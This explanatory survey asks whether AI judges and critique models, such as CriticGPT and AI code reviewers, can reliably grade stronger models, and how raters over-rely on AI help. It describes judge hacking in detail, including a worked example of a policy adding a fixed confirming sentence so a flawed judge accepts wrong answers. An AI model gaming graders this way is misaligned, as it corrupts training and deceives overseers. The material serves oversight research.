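# Whether AI judges and critique models can keep pace with the models they grade

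## What AI judges and critics do, and what it would mean for them to keep pace

An AI judge is a language model that grades the output of another language model. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name. It found that GPT-4's preferences between chatbot answers matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as two humans matched each other. Judges were then meant as a cheap substitute for the people who compared chatbots. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists newer uses, including filtering training data and supplying the rewards from which other models learn. When a judge supplies rewards, its mistakes change the model being trained, not just its place in a ranking.

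Human ability to check work is roughly fixed while models improve, so human graders may miss a growing share of errors. Developers propose AI graders in response because the graders are also language models and improve along with the models they grade. Whether they improve fast enough depends on the grading task and on what counts as keeping pace.

### How a policy learns from a grader

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces outputs, a grader scores them, and training makes the kinds of output that scored well more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from people, usually through a reward model trained on people's choices between outputs to predict which they would prefer. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the scores come from an AI judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training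 Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, expect RLAIF to spread because it needs no answer key, and they think it natural for a previous-generation model to grade the next one. The judge would then often be weaker than the policy.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one round of training into four steps, using a common algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The policy first samples a group of outputs for one prompt. The grader then gives each output a reward. Next, the algorithm turns each reward into an "advantage", which measures how far the output did better or worse than its group:

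advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Finally, the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a judge grades eight answers to a maths problem, three right and five wrong, and gives a reward of 1 to each answer it accepts and 0 to each it rejects. It accepts the three right answers and, by mistake, one wrong one. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so GRPO gives every accepted answer an advantage of +1 and every rejected answer −1. Training therefore reinforces the accepted wrong answer as strongly as the right ones. Nothing later in the training loop corrects this, because the loop contains no ground truth (labels known to be right independently of the judge). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty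 graders, observes that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts.

How much harm a judge's errors do depends on whether they have a pattern. If a judge errs at random, the wrong answers it accepts have nothing in common for the policy to learn. Rad and colleagues show that the direction of learning in this case depends on Youden's J, the share of right answers that the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong answers by J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the gap has the same sign as J. Wrong answers die out when J is above zero, though more slowly the noisier the judge, and take over when J is below zero. Training runs on Python programming tasks with artificial noise showed the predicted switch at zero.

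However, language models do not make errors at random. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example from training a small policy on school maths. The policy was asked how many pictures three people drew in total. It correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but gave the sum as 31 instead of 41. A judge with almost five times as many parameters accepted the answer. Fluent solutions with one slip near the end are a recognisable kind of output, and if the judge tends to accept them, training will produce more of them.

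A policy can also learn from wrongful rejections to refuse questions it could answer correctly. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer factual questions or to say "I don't know". The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states, such as the Roman Republic, that the model answered correctly, but a strict judge rejected eleven of those answers. The researchers then tested the model on former-state capitals that it had known before training but that were not in the training questions, and it refused 98% of them. When they blocked the words "I don't know", it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly, so it had not forgotten those capitals. To test whether the rejections caused the refusals, they copied the same judge's verdicts at a more lenient setting and changed only the twelve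 on former-state capitals by hand. The model refused 5% of the time when all twelve were acceptances and 90% when all twelve were rejections.

### Judges, reward models and critics

A judge gives a verdict or a score, often after writing out some reasoning. A reward model gives only a score. A critic, or critique model, describes the flaws it finds in an output for a human or a judge to read, and it need not give a verdict or score. One model can do more than one of these jobs, and *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) treats the result, the explanation and the suggestions for improvement as separate outputs of a single judge. The roles are still worth separating, because a critic can find a real flaw and fail to convince its reader. In the debate experiments of Kenton and colleagues, for instance, a policy writes a solution, the same policy argues against it as critic, and a weaker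 judge reads both and decides.

Judges also differ in how many outputs they see at once. In single scoring, the judge grades one output on its own. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two, which helps when the difference is too subtle for a scale, but both outputs may be wrong. The two formats can also disagree. Li and colleagues note that an output with a score of 5 may lose a direct comparison with one that scored 4. The order of the outputs can change the verdict too. When Zheng and colleagues showed judges two similar answers and then swapped their order, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases and the other two judges did so in fewer than half. These were 2023 models, and even people found the answers hard to tell apart.

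A larger difference is whether the judge has a reference answer to compare the output against. Without one, it must work out the right answer itself or go by how convincing the output looks. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten maths questions, showing the answers to each in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as right in 14 of 20 trials. Asking it to reason step by step cut that to 6, and giving it a reference solution cut it to 3. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, so its errors came partly from being misled by the answers it was shown. The sample is tiny, but *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes the same weakness in much newer models, which judge more by plausibility than by correctness when they have no reference.

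Judging without a reference answer matters most here because, as Kenton and colleagues point out, a developer who had the right answers would simply train on them. Some newer judges run code or search for documents before they decide, and You and colleagues treat these as a separate class, "agent-as-a-judge". Such tools can supply evidence missing from the output, but only where there is something to run or look up.

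### Measuring a judge's accuracy

Researchers measure a judge by giving it outputs whose correct grades they already know and counting four outcomes. The table uses invented counts for two judges that grade the same 1,000 answers, 900 of them right and 100 wrong.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (true positives, TP) | 890 | 810 |
| Right answers rejected (false negatives, FN) | 10 | 90 |
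| Wrong answers accepted (false positives, FP) | 80 | 20 |
| Wrong answers rejected (true negatives, TN) | 20 | 80 |
| Plain accuracy | 91% | 89% |
| True positive rate | 99% | 90% |
| True negative rate | 20% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 59% | 85% |
| Matthews correlation | 0.33 | 0.56 |

Judge A has the higher plain accuracy but is nearly useless for catching errors. The true positive rate is the share of right answers that a judge accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, which is 80% for Judge A. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive and true negative rates. A judge that accepts everything has a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as a coin toss, however few wrong answers the test contains.

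Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) give a real example of such a pair in *Balanced Accuracy*. Two judges had to flag safety violations, which made up 8.3% of the outputs. The judge with 90% plain accuracy caught 57% of the violations, and the one with 85% caught 76%. They recommend balanced accuracy, which is equivalent to Youden's J (J is twice the balanced accuracy, minus one). Plain accuracy is enough for pairwise comparison, since each pair has one better and one worse answer.

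The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, draws on all four counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

MCC runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the verdicts have no relation to the truth. Kenton and colleagues chose it to follow a judge through training because it reflects errors in both directions and is less distorted than plain accuracy by an uneven mix of right and wrong answers. The mix still affects MCC somewhat, and with the same two rates, Judge B would score 0.70 on an even mix instead of 0.56. The mix changes constantly as a policy trains, so a moderate fall in MCC is best read alongside the two rates.

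The reward curve itself is a poor guide. Zhou writes the judge's acceptance rate as a sum of two parts, accepted right answers and accepted wrong ones:

acceptance = accuracy × true positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false positive rate

If the policy's accuracy fell from 90% to 50%, Judge A's acceptance rate would fall only from 97% to 89%, while Judge B's would fall from 83% to 55%. A developer who watched Judge A's rewards would see little sign of the decline.

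### Three meanings of keeping pace

The claim that graders keep pace can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

- (a) The judge's accuracy on the current policy's outputs does not fall as policies improve.
- (b) The judge's accuracy holds while a policy is trained against it.
- (c) The critic still adds to what a human or a weaker judge would find alone.

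Testing (a) requires fresh outputs from each new policy, because a judge that scores well on an older policy's errors may do worse on a newer one's. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that stronger models make errors that are harder to detect. Developers may also switch to a newer judge, so (a) compares two improving systems.

Under meaning (b), training selects for outputs that the same judge scores highly, so the policy may learn to raise its scores without doing the task better, which researchers call judge hacking. The simplest test uses a fixed judge, whose weights do not change during training. Kenton and colleagues treat a fall in MCC during training as the sign of hacking.

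A judge can meet (a) but fail (b). For example, a judge might reject 90% of the wrong answers from this year's policy and 90% of those from next year's, but accept any answer that ends "Substituting back confirms the result", whether or not this is true. If one wrong answer in 200 ends this way, the flaw lowers the judge's rejection rate by less than half a percentage point, and an ordinary test would miss it.

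Now a developer trains the policy against this judge. On a problem too hard for the policy, all eight sampled answers are wrong, and the judge accepts only the one with the sentence. The mean reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so that answer gets an advantage of about +2.6 and the other seven about −0.4 each. The judge also accepts one in ten wrong answers without the sentence, but it accepts every wrong answer that has it. Over many such groups, the policy learns to include the sentence. The judge rejects 45% of the policy's wrong answers once half of them contain the sentence, and fewer than 5% once 95% do.

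*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested how a checker's errors affect the policy trained against it. The researchers altered an exact checker for sums of decimals so that it also accepted any output containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy's true accuracy rose and then stalled below its normal level. When it was "python", accuracy fell to almost zero because the policy began writing out code and making up the result. The initial error rate did not predict the damage. A checker that wrongly accepted near misses on one side of the true answer did more harm than one that accepted them on both sides, though it made fewer errors at the start. The researchers planted these flaws by hand in a rule-based program, so the experiments show what a small patterned error can do, but not how often real judges contain one that a policy will find.

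A judge's accuracy before training still matters somewhat. Gupta and Joshi report one study in which judges at or below 81% accuracy left a policy worse than it started, while judges at or above 92% improved it. In another study, however, a far more accurate checker raised the policy's results by only 0.8 points. They conclude that accuracy measured before training is a poor predictor of robustness during training, which is a reason to treat (a) and (b) as separate claims.

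Meaning (c) concerns the difference between results with the critic and results without it. Suppose reviewers find 60 of 100 errors in one policy's work on their own, and 75 with a critic's help. For the next policy, they find 30 of 100 on their own and 50 with help. The critic now helps them find 20 more errors, up from 15, so (c) holds even though they miss half of the errors instead of a quarter. An accurate critic can also add nothing, either because reviewers would have found the same flaws without it or because they don't believe it.

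## Critique models that help human raters find errors

Researchers first trained critique models to help people, so the longest-running evidence on whether these models are useful comes from experiments with human raters. These experiments can compare raters who have AI help with raters who don't, or with the AI working alone. The comparison with the AI alone becomes more important as critique models improve, because a developer has little reason to pay raters if the AI's grades are just as accurate without them.

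### One model that answers, detects flaws and describes them

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to find flaws in summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. The researchers trained a single model to imitate human examples of several tasks. The model learned to answer questions, estimate the probability that a given answer contained a flaw, and write a critique describing a flaw. In one example, a story about a quiet king takes place in the video game Minecraft, but the summary places it in a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the summary should mention the game. Because the same model learned both to answer and to criticise, the critic could draw on whatever the answering model had learned.

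To test whether critiques helped people, the researchers asked raters to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some raters worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The assisted raters listed about 50% more flaws. On summaries that the model had written, unassisted raters found at least one flaw 54% of the time, and assisted raters 78%. The assisted raters adopted about as many of the model's critiques as unassisted raters found flaws, and wrote about half that number themselves, so the model's critiques replaced part of their own search as well as adding to it.

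Assisted raters might have listed more flaws only because they believed whatever the model wrote. To test this, the researchers asked people to write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and record it. Raters found the recorded flaw 45% of the time with assistance and 27% without. The people who wrote these summaries also checked the raters' critiques and judged 71% valid with assistance and 73% without, so the additional critiques were about as sound as the rest. Across the whole experiment, assistance increased the number of serious flaws raters found, but the largest increase was in minor flaws.

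Saunders and colleagues also compared models of different ability. Fewer than 15% of summaries from the weakest models had no flaw that raters could find, compared with over 30% from the strongest, so flaws in the strongest models' summaries were fewer and harder to find. Yet when a summary did have a flaw, the strongest models were more likely to write a helpful critique of it. In this experiment, critics improved faster than their task became harder. The researchers had no strong reason to think this would hold in general. The trend was less consistent on artificial tasks such as adding long numbers, and they had not used reinforcement learning on either the answers or the critiques. Their raters could also check a summary in about ten minutes, so the experiment did not cover the work people most need help with.

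### Flaws that a model detects but does not describe

A critic helps a person only if it can describe the problems it detects. Saunders and colleagues tested this by comparing how well a model generates answers, distinguishes good ones from poor ones, and criticises them.

1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. The generator's score is the quality of one of them taken at random.
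3. For the discriminator's score, the researchers keep the answer that the model considers less likely to contain a flaw.
4. For the critique score, the model criticises both answers, and a person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is. The researchers keep the answer with the less serious flaw.

The researchers can then compare each method's choice with one of the same two answers picked at random, counting a tie as half a win. A method that always chose the better answer would score 75%, because the random pick would be the same answer half the time, and one that did no better than chance would score 50%. If the discriminator's choices are better than those based on critiques, the model can detect differences in quality that its critiques don't convey to a person.

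On summaries, the discriminator did better than critiques. Larger models improved at both tasks, but the discriminator's lead stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. Among the artificial tasks, the discriminator led on a logic puzzle, while critiques led on addition and reading comprehension. Models may therefore detect flaws that they do not state, at least on some tasks. Saunders and colleagues point out that part of the lead on summaries could have another cause. A discriminator might recognise the writing style of a person whose summaries are often poor, and mark a summary down without detecting any particular flaw.

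Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, found a similar gap on harder material. They built five datasets of long solutions, in fields from medicine to programming, with experts' notes on the errors. They asked five models whether each solution was flawed and, if so, what was wrong with it. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at recognising flawed solutions, but much worse at naming the first error. The other two models did well on both, so the gap varies by model. All five models date from early 2025 or before. Another language model decided whether each named error matched the experts' notes, which could have introduced mistakes.

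### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied critique models to computer code rather than summaries, and trained them with reinforcement learning instead of imitation. Its critic, CriticGPT, was a model from the GPT-4 family. It read a programming question with ChatGPT's answer, quoted parts of the code and described what was wrong with each.

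For most of the training data, contractors inserted a subtle bug into code written by ChatGPT and then described the bug as if they had caught it in a review. In one case the code was meant to create several separate lists. The contractor changed one line so that it created several references to the same list, so a change to one would change them all. Contractors could also consult an existing critic, and the researchers asked them to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

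When raters judge a critique of unedited code, they may not know whether the critique is right or what it has missed. Planting a bug in the code solved this problem, because raters could check whether the critique found the bug. Raters agreed with each other less when they compared critiques of unedited code, and critique models trained only on such comparisons did much worse.

After inserting a bug, the contractor compared four critiques of the edited code, three from models and one based on the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor scored each critique on whether it covered all the serious problems, caught the planted bug, and contained invented bugs or trivial complaints, and on its overall quality. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored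 highly. Because CriticGPT was itself a policy trained against a reward model, it could in principle have learned to write critiques that merely looked good to raters. The planted bugs reduced this risk by giving raters something definite to check.

The last step took place after training. A search procedure generated 28 critiques of each answer by making the critic quote further passages of the code, and then chose the critique with the highest total:

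total = reward model's score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

Suppose one critique has two comments and a reward score of 1.0, and another has four comments and a score of 0.6. A length modifier of 0.1 per comment brings the totals to 1.2 and 1.0, so the search picks the shorter critique. A modifier of 0.3 brings them to 1.6 and 1.8, so it picks the longer one. A higher modifier catches more bugs but also raises more false alarms, and the developer can change it without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training a policy, because finding out would have required a separate round of data collection for each setting.

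### CriticGPT against human reviewers

OpenAI compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool it used to train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each item. CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than they did. Other contractors, who did not know who had written which critique, preferred the model's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on natural errors. (The Decoder reports the 63% as a comparison with ChatGPT's critiques, but McAleese and colleagues state in their abstract that the comparison was with human ones.)

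McAleese and colleagues say the contractors scored lower mainly because they wrote fewer comments. Some contractors did not know the relevant programming libraries, and some of the bugs were very hard. The researchers acknowledge that better reviewers could surely have done better, but OpenAI was training on these contractors' judgements.

The researchers estimated that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining to catch as many inserted bugs as CriticGPT did even without the search step. This is a rough extrapolation, but it suggests that specialised training can improve critics before the next generation of models arrives.

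CriticGPT's main weakness was false alarms. It invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. Across the models the researchers tried, those that invented more bugs also caught more real ones, since a longer list of complaints is more likely to include any given bug.

Teams of one contractor and CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT did alone. The contractor started from CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit or delete them and add new ones. Contractors often deleted comments but added new ones less often. The teams' critiques were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, and The Decoder reports that they beat the unassisted contractors' critiques in 60% of comparisons. However, they were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. The contractors improved on CriticGPT's critiques by removing false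 alarms.

Newer models show a similar pattern when reviewing scientific papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Points from each paper's best-rated human reviewer were correct 92.3% of the time. The three AI reviewers were correct 6 to 10 percentage points less often but raised more significant issues. Readers of AI reviews therefore gain important criticisms but must also reject more false ones.

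### Natural errors and the difficulty of judging a critique

McAleese and colleagues found that inserted bugs were more severe on average, and harder for people to catch, than the errors models make on their own. The natural errors in their test had the opposite bias, because the test included only errors that a rater had already spotted. Neither set fairly represents the natural errors that raters miss, which are the ones where a critic would help most.

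The researchers also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer and the critique. In 24% of cases, this person agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters who saw no critique gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of the difference may be because the critic selected which answers to send for review, and part because reviewers believed critiques too readily. Even so, the result suggests that the critic found natural errors that raters had missed.

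Finding more errors does not guarantee a better policy. McAleese and colleagues assumed it would lead to one and did not test this, because training separate policies with and without assisted raters was too expensive. They noted that a critic could introduce consistent biases into the ratings. As the calculation in the previous section showed, a policy can learn from a consistent error much more easily than from a random one. Their tests also used short code and did not cover bugs spread over many parts of a program.

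A human must still judge each critique, and Recchia and colleagues give some idea of how hard this is. They used an early version of GPT-4 to write explanations of whether 648 programs worked. Expert programmers found problems in 323 of the explanations that had reached the right verdict, although in some cases the researchers had told the model which verdict to defend. When experts had to say what was wrong with an explanation, their account matched the reference 60% of the time if the verdict was wrong, but only 26% of the time if the verdict was right and the reasoning was faulty. Some of these mismatches may be reasonable disagreements about what the main fault was.

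People also struggle to find errors without a critic. In the medical dataset, mostly questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly, a single clinician accepted 92% of the right answers but rejected only 44% of the flawed ones. Almost all the models Recchia and colleagues tested did better. Experts remained well ahead of every model only in the dataset on Lojban, a constructed language with few speakers.

### AI code review in daily use

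Code review is the most common practical use of critics as help for people, because programmers routinely check each other's work. In an early controlled experiment, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) asked 29 developers to review small programs containing planted issues, sometimes without help and sometimes starting from a review by GPT-4. The results were discouraging. Developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 had raised, and they found more minor issues than they did alone, but they did not find more of the severe ones. They concentrated on the places GPT-4 had pointed out instead of searching the rest of the code.

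For a third set of reviews, Tufano and colleagues gave the developers a list of every planted issue and presented it as the work of an AI. Even this perfect review saved no time, because the developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. The experiment included only 72 reviews, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit, and GPT-4 is now an old model. But the time needed to check comments does not depend on the model's age, and it has influenced later tools.

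Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex coding models. Unlike CriticGPT, it can search a whole codebase and run code, which helped it catch more serious problems with fewer false alarms. They deliberately let it miss some bugs so that its comments would be more reliable, arguing that developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. A comment is worth making, on their account, when this sum is positive:

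P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves a developer an hour, any comment takes five minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes ten minutes more. A comment with a 50% chance of being right then saves 20 minutes on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 8. Showing a comment saves time on average only if its chance of being right is above about 21%. For graders that supply rewards in training, Trębacz and colleagues instead accept more false alarms to catch as many errors as possible. They therefore treat the developer's assistant and the training grader as separate models, so success as an assistant is only indirect evidence that a similar model would grade well in training.

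OpenAI uses the reviewer on all its own code changes, and by October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 outside changes a day. Within the company, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This rate shows that people find many of the comments useful, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

Trębacz and colleagues also looked for signs that the reviewer was falling behind the model whose code it checked. Developers acted on 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% on human-written changes. In a separate test on known bugs, it consistently found a larger share of those in human-written code. The researchers consider it similarly effective on both, and the two kinds of code may contain different kinds of bugs. The lower results on Codex's code are still a concern, because Codex and the reviewer are the same underlying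 model and may share blind spots. The test could not fully measure such blind spots because it included only bugs that people had already identified.

An AI reviewer can make useful comments and still miss most defects. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark of 584 code changes, the best AI reviewers caught about a third of the known defects. Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful 78.0% of the time, but it caught only 8.1% of the defects. *CR-Bench-v2* concludes that such tools should assist human reviewers and not decide on their own whether to accept a change.

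*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 proposed code changes, in which developers acted on many AI comments but complained that others were faulty or irrelevant. The changes also took longer on average to complete. A tool that makes only a few, reliable comments avoids these problems, but a developer may then take its silence as proof that the code is safe. Trębacz and colleagues call this kind of over-reliance a serious risk.

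### When raters trust the assistant too much

An assistant can raise a rater's average accuracy while making the rater less useful. For example, an AI might be right on 80 of 100 items, while a rater working alone is right on 60 of those 80 and 10 of the other 20. If the rater starts copying the AI every time, the rater's score rises from 70 to 80, but the rater no longer corrects any of the AI's errors, and the developer could get the same 80 from the AI alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that this can happen when an assistant gives raters an answer with a persuasive explanation.

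In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, tested how the form of assistance affects this risk. They built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Paid online raters then checked sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Different groups saw different parts of the fact-checker's output, and one group saw none.

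Raters who saw the evidence, the reasoning and the verdict became much more accurate where the AI was right but significantly less accurate where it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not clearly improve. Raters who saw only search results and quotations did improve. They were 79.3% accurate where the AI was right, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters, and did no worse than unassisted raters where it was wrong. A short debate, with one AI argument for each verdict, prevented over-reliance but did not make raters more accurate. The researchers suspect that some raters ignored the text because there was too much of it.

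Two later studies tried other kinds of help. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed raters the two most likely answers from GPT-5-mini, each with an explanation. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. Some raters saw three candidate answers from a Claude Sonnet model in random order, and others worked through subtasks for which a Gemini model suggested answers. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy compared with unassisted raters.

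| Help shown to raters | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations (Jain and colleagues) | +8.0 | +2.5 (not significant) |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict (Jain and colleagues) | about +15 | significant fall |
| Two candidate answers (Xu and colleagues) | +17.4 | +5.3 (not significant) |
| Three candidate answers (Shi and colleagues) | +7.3 | −16.1 |
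| Subtasks with suggested answers (Shi and colleagues) | +11.5 | −14.4 |

Every kind of help in the table made raters more accurate on items the AI got right, but none clearly did so on items it got wrong. The large drops in accuracy come from Shi and colleagues. On items the Sonnet model got wrong, their raters were right 36.7% of the time when they worked alone and 20.6% when they saw the model's candidate answers. The other two studies measured these effects only on items where the AI was unsure, which may be why they found less harm. Shi and colleagues did not design their study to isolate the effect of assistance, and they call the differences observational. Still, their raters often passed over a correct answer they had been shown. On one deception dataset, when the AI's first choice was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11% of the raters who picked a candidate picked the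 right one.

Breaking a task into parts can also leave out the question that matters. Xu and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to divide each task into subtasks, then asked people about the ones where the model was least confident. For conversations in which an AI might be acting deceptively, the subtasks were about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice. None were about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, and accuracy did not improve.

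None of these studies tested a critic exactly like CriticGPT, which describes flaws without proposing its own answer. The closest comparison is the fact-checker's reasoning, and Jain and colleagues found that raters relied on it too much when it came with a verdict. A critique also implies a verdict, since it tells the rater that something is wrong.

### Whether assisted raters still add anything to the AI alone

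Assisted raters can still improve on a strong AI rater, but in recent studies the gain has been small and has depended on sending them the right items. Jain and colleagues report the clearest success. Their AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unassisted raters. Even with help, raters who judged every sentence were less accurate than the AI.

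The researchers then used the AI's confidence to divide the work between it and the raters. They ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured how often the runs agreed. On the 280 sentences with the least agreement, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters were right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When the raters also saw the AI's evidence, accuracy rose to 91.3%.

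Practice may account for some of this last gain, because people from earlier rounds could join the final group. In a later round, unassisted raters had improved so much that the combined system reached 90.3% without helping them. Seeing evidence no longer made a significant difference to these practised raters, and seeing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made them worse. The researchers also chose the dividing line on the same data they used to measure the result, which tends to inflate it.

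Xu and colleagues could not reproduce the gain on a wider range of tasks. GPT-5-mini alone was right on 68.9% of items, and the best combination with human answers reached 69.3%. Their study was too small to tell whether that difference was real. Unassisted raters were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, which left little room for improvement. The AI's confidence also did little to identify those items. On the deception tasks, it was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

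Human raters were more useful in the larger study by Shi and colleagues. Majority votes of unassisted raters were right on 62.5% of items and the Sonnet model on 65.3%, but they often erred on different items. A system that always chose the correct answer when either gave it would have been right on 78.0%. The raters' errors also overlapped less with either model's errors than the two models' errors did with each other, so adding a human opinion could help more than adding a second model's.

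The methods that Shi and colleagues tried for choosing between human and AI answers captured almost none of this potential. On average, the best version of each did 0.3 points worse than using the better of the two sources. Assistance also reduced the potential. Unaided raters were right and the Sonnet model wrong on 12.7% of all items, but this fell to about 7% when raters saw the model's candidate answers. The raters in all three studies were online workers, and specialists might correct more of an AI's errors. Shi and colleagues suggest asking raters for their own judgement before showing them any advice, which would at least preserve the corrections they can already make.

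## Whether checking an answer stays easier than producing it

If human raters add little to a strong AI judge, the judge has to be accurate mostly on its own. The main reason to think it can be is that checking work is often easier than doing it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued that as long as this is true, people with AI help have an advantage over AI systems of similar ability and can keep training them on harder tasks. By the same reasoning, an AI judge could grade a model as capable as itself.

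The argument has three steps:

1. For many tasks, checking an answer takes much less work than finding one.
2. A language model acting as judge can carry out this easier check.
3. As models become stronger, they stay better at checking answers than at producing them.

### Tasks that are quick to check

Computer science makes this idea precise with NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Filling a large Sudoku grid, for example, may take a long search, but checking a full one takes a single pass over its rows, columns and boxes. Most computer scientists believe that many NP problems have no comparably quick method of solution. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone with a check can also find a solution by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the whole difference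 lies in how much computation the search takes. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to reasoning, where a solver must discover a chain of deductions that leads to the conclusion, while a checker only has to confirm that each link is valid.

However, NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, so the analogy can't show how many real tasks are quick to check. Outside NP, checking an answer can be harder than producing it. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will. A judge can partly avoid this difficulty by rejecting any answer it can't verify, but it will then reject some correct ones.

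Leike also cites peer review as everyday evidence. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of their decisions to accept or reject. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and agreement does not prove that either was right. Leike accepts that there are exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and deliberately hidden flaws may be much harder to find than ordinary ones. The second exception matters for training, because training against a judge favours flaws that the judge misses.

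Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives examples where checking an answer is easier than producing it, about as hard, or harder. A Sudoku solution is trivial to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. A new diet takes a few seconds to propose but years to test.

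### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the comparison between checking and producing into a measurement. A model writes 128 answers to each question and then judges each of them. The researchers discard the answers that it rejects or scores poorly, and compare the accuracy of the rest with the accuracy of the full set. The difference is the generation-verification gap. Because a model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point, they also divide the gap by the room for improvement:

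gap = accuracy after filtering − accuracy before

relative gap = gap / (1 − accuracy before)

Suppose a model gets a question right in 60 of 100 attempts, and as judge it accepts 54 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. After filtering, 54 of 74 answers are right, or 73%. The gap is 13 percentage points and the relative gap is 32%. (This is a different gap from the one that Saunders and colleagues measured, between the flaws a model detects and those it describes.)

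With a judge that simply accepts or rejects, the gap follows from Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate:

gap = accuracy × (1 − accuracy) × J / acceptance rate

A positive gap therefore means only that the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The judge in the example has a positive gap even though it accepts half of the wrong answers.

### When a quick check exists but the model cannot do it

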